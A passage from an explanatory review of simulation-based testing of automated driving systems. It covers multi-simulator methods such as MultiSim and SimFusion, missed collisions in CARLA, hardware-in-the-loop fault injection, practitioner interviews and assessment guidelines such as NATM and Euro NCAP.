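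Three studies in the mapping used atmospheric chambers, which surround a real sensor or vehicle with artificial rain, fog or spray. Engineers could use readings from such a chamber to set the parameters of a rain routine before using it to test driving.

### Checking one simulator against another

Because physical tests are expensive, some researchers compare simulators with each other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents MultiSim, which runs every test in two simulators. The study used three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) and three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. On one road with three bends, the same network kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in the other two simulators.

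MultiSim's genetic search favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both simulators, and by similar distances. The researchers ran a sample of the failures five times in the third simulator and called a failure valid only if the car failed in all five runs. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for a search that used one simulator.

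The gap overstates MultiSim's advantage. Its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to pass one more check, whereas failures from a single simulator had to pass two. If each check independently passed 69% of failures, 47% would pass both, and 69% of those that passed the first would pass the second, close to MultiSim's 70%. A tester might therefore get similar reliability by searching in one simulator and rerunning the failures in another. An existing method that does roughly this, in both directions, reached 65%.

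The best pair of simulators also depended on the driving software being tested. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one network but only 25% for another, so a tester can't rely on the same pair for every driving system.

### SimFusion: when to trust a cheap simulator

Running every test in two detailed simulators takes a lot of computing time. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead combine a slow simulator with one that runs 1.8 to 4 times as fast. They tested Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path. For Autoware Mini, the slow simulator was CARLA, with simulated LiDAR and detailed physics. The fast one gave the software the exact positions of obstacles and calculated the car's motion from simple equations.

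SimFusion works as follows:

1. Run a set of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
3. During a genetic search, use the cheap simulator if the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8. Otherwise, use the expensive one.
4. Rerun any failures from the cheap simulator in the expensive one, and discard those that don't recur.

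The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search, over six searches.

| Software and scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 16.7 | 76.2 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini, vehicle cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 177.3 |
| FrenetiX, highway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 43.8 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the compute-intensive simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs in that simulator during the search. The failures were also more varied. In the pedestrian scenario, for example, they covered 94% of the groups into which the researchers had sorted all known failures, compared with 60% for the compute-intensive simulator alone.

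Speed explains only part of this. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion ran 410 tests per search and the slower simulator ran 360, but 60% of SimFusion's tests failed, compared with 20% of the slower simulator's. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier. To check, they replaced it with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. A random choice would therefore have found about 36 failures with FrenetiX, still more than twice the slower simulator's 16. Most of the gain seems to come from mixing the simulators, though the experiment doesn't establish why, and a smaller part from the classifier's choices.

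The search times exclude the final reruns of failures and the 7.4 hours spent collecting training data for Autoware Mini. Spreading those hours over six searches raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

### Agreement on passes is easy

The low-compute and high-compute simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. In nearly all of these, the car passed in both simulators. It failed in both in just 1.7% of all scenarios. Autoware Mini failed in at least one simulator in about 23% of scenarios, but it failed in both in only one in 14 of these.

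Two unrelated simulators could agree this often by chance. The published precision and recall figures imply that, in the pair that agreed on 62.3% of scenarios, one simulator failed the car in 26% of them and the other in 15%. If the verdicts had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement would be

0.74 × 0.85 + 0.26 × 0.15 = 0.67,

which is higher than what the researchers observed. For the other pair, chance would produce about 77.5% agreement, almost the same as the actual figure. A search chose some of these scenarios, so agreement may be better in ordinary traffic. But an agreement rate means little unless the tester also reports how often each simulator fails the car.

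The paper is also inconsistent about which error is more common. According to the text, the fast simulator's errors are mostly failures that it misses and the slow one detects, but the precision and recall figures imply that they are mostly false alarms. A separate check also found many missed failures. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator during the search and reran them in the slow one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% with FrenetiX. Such losses are acceptable when the goal is to collect failures, but not when it is to show that a fault is harmless.

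SimFusion would also need a different lightweight simulator to test sensor faults, because its current one has no LiDAR for a tester to tilt. The current one could still help find traffic that is demanding for the fault-free car, leaving the more compute-intensive simulator to test the faults.

### When both simulators are wrong

All of SimFusion's results depend on treating the more compute-intensive simulator as correct, but that simulator has errors of its own. For Autoware Mini, CARLA advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 10 metres per second moves 1.5 metres per step, but the researchers counted a pedestrian test as failed if the moving car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian.

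A second simulator helps less if it shares the first one's errors. Suppose 70 of 100 simulated failures would also happen on the road and 30 are false alarms, and that a second simulator reproduces 63 (90%) of the real failures. If its errors mostly differ from the first one's, it might reproduce only six (20%) of the false alarms, and 91% of the failures found in both simulators would be real. If it shares most of the first one's errors and reproduces 24 (80%) of the false alarms, only 72% would be real, barely more than the original 70%.

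Simulators can share errors because they use the same software. Udacity and Donkey, for example, both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, whereas BeamNG lets them deform. The tester can also introduce the same error into both simulators. If Tian and colleagues connected FADE's fault models to a second simulator, any mistake in the formula for a tilted LiDAR would affect both simulators in the same way, so agreement between them could not be used to check the formula.

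A simulator can fail to record even a collision. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *ICSFuzz* that CARLA's collision detector sometimes misses contacts between simulated objects. In one case, the corner of a car hit a bicycle's rear wheel and knocked the bicycle over, but the detector reported nothing.

ICSFuzz starts with collisions that the detector recognises, such as a car running into a slower vehicle, and changes the distance, speed or angle in small steps. It records an ignored collision if the boxes that enclose the two objects overlap by more than a set amount while the detector reports no contact. In 36 hours, it found 473 ignored collisions of ten types. DriveFuzz, with the same check added, found 12 of three types.

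A box around a bicycle contains a lot of empty space, so an overlap doesn't prove contact. But CARLA's developers confirmed all the discovered cases, so the problem is real. The total of 473 doesn't show how often the detector fails in ordinary tests, because Fu and colleagues were looking for such cases and the total includes many small variations on the same crash.

For a tool like FADE, a missed collision in either run could lead to a wrong result. In the faulty run, it would hide a violation. In the fault-free run, it would make the scenario look safe, and FADE might then attribute a crash to the fault when it also happens without the fault. FADE used a different simulator, but the same safeguard would work in any simulator. Testers could calculate contacts from the recorded positions and sizes of the road users, then compare the result with the detector's. This would also help when a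 detector reports too many collisions, as when CARLA once reported five for a single street barrier.

### Real computers in simulated traffic

Testers can remove one source of disagreement by running the driving software on the kind of computer a car would carry. *ADDT* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware-in-the-loop bench in which a small NVIDIA computer runs the driving software and a workstation simulates the traffic. Yuan and Kurdahi later used this bench for FaultGene.

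The bench can delay or drop camera frames, supply the wrong position and angle for a camera, and flip bits in the processors while the software is running. Dropping 2% of frames hardly affected sharp turns but reduced the success rate for overtaking to 87.5%. At a drop rate of 10%, overtaking success fell to about 55%.

At ten frames a second, a 10% drop rate removes one frame per second on average. If the losses are random, a camera loses three frames in a row only about once every two minutes, so gaps of one or two frames probably caused most of the failures. One missing frame leaves 0.2 seconds between pictures, during which a vehicle approaching at 10 metres per second comes 2 metres closer. A loose connector that interrupts the camera for half a second at a time could have a very different effect at the same drop rate.

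Flipped bits did the most harm in the control software. On sharp turns, the modular driving system succeeded in 91% of runs with one such error and 67% with five. In an overtaking test, flipped bits in the perception software hid the vehicle ahead for three frames, so the planner treated the road as clear and the car crashed.

Much of the bench remains simulated, including the road, the other drivers, the cameras, the tyres and the brakes. The simulator supplies the images, so the bench can't reveal how a real image sensor behaves when it overheats. To simulate a misaligned camera, the bench changes the camera position and angle that the software uses in its calculations, but leaves the image the same. A camera that really tilted would lose part of the scene at one edge.

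Yu and colleagues compared the bench's timing with real data by running the software on both recorded and simulated drives. The processing times were distributed very similarly. In simulation, the software exceeded their 100-millisecond limit when a scene contained more than 40 objects. The recordings had no comparable data for such crowded scenes, so they had not checked the bench's most worrying timing result against real data.

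Preparing each fault test for the bench takes engineers a lot of work. FaultGene, published in October 2026, uses a language model to write the test programs. Yuan and Kurdahi had the model write programs for 600 combinations of a scenario and a fault, compared the results with hand-made tests on the bench, and had the model correct the mismatches. After training on the corrected programs, the model wrote tests for 200 new combinations. For the modular system, 89% of these compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a model without this training. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that using the model cuts preparation time by a factor of 72.

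A generated test program may run but still not test the fault hard enough. With 10% of frames missing, the modular system overtook successfully somewhat more often in FaultGene's tests than in the hand-made ones. A developer could use the generated tests to find which manoeuvres are sensitive to a fault, then measure the failure rate with carefully prepared tests.

### What practitioners report

Professional testers of driving systems also combine several kinds of test. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. Nearly all described testing computer models of the system first, then the real software, then real hardware and finally whole vehicles. They often return to an earlier stage when the software or the scenarios change.

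The practitioners move tests into simulation where they can, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. One explained that simulation may be enough to check what a function does, but can't expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. For sensor faults, this would mean searching through thousands of cracks and tilts in simulation, and using a vehicle to check the fault models and the most important results. Equipping that vehicle can take considerable work, since engineers may have to add cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read its internal signals.

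Nine interviews can show how companies work but not how common each practice is, especially as the researchers already had contacts with seven of the interviewees. The other 2026 industry study, Song and colleagues' review at a single car maker, provides a rough measure of priorities. Its five raters gave the credibility of simulation and the reality gap an average of 4.2 out of 5, third behind the two questions about end-to-end systems at 4.4. One rater choosing one step higher would have closed that difference, so the reality gap may matter just as much to them.

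### What assessors ask for

Assessors also need to know when simulation results count as evidence. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has published guidelines on a "new assessment/test method" (NATM) for automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing simulated tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. The virtual testing protocol of Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, requires physical tests and checks of the simulation model. The guidelines are recommendations and the ratings are meant for car buyers, so neither is a legal condition for putting an automated vehicle on the road.

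FADE's evidence is incomplete by the standard in the guidelines, because Tian and colleagues physically tested only six of its 24 fault models. Their results for a tilted LiDAR may support conclusions about other small tilts in similar scenarios, but they don't validate the simulated cracked lens. A developer would need to validate that fault model separately, for example by showing that real and simulated cracks affect the camera network in the same way.

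Euro NCAP's protocol also allows perfect perception in some simulated tests, meaning the software receives the true positions of other road users. These tests are reasonable for checking whether a car brakes hard enough once it has detected a pedestrian, but they can't support any claim about a tilted LiDAR or a dirty lens, because those faults affect perception, which the simulation leaves out.

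Neither document settles how closely a simulator must match reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to turn such recommendations into measurable limits for particular claims. For example, if the claim is that a car tolerates a one-degree LiDAR tilt, the limit could be the maximum share of simulated passes that may fail on the road. ASAM, an organisation that develops standards for the car industry, is working on a way to exchange information about simulation quality, but had not released a standard as of October 2026.

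Such evidence can also become outdated. If Baidu changed how Apollo combines camera and LiDAR data, earlier physical tests with a tilted LiDAR might no longer apply, but a comparison of real and simulated braking distances would still hold. A developer who records which physical tests support which claims can repeat only the tests that an update affects.
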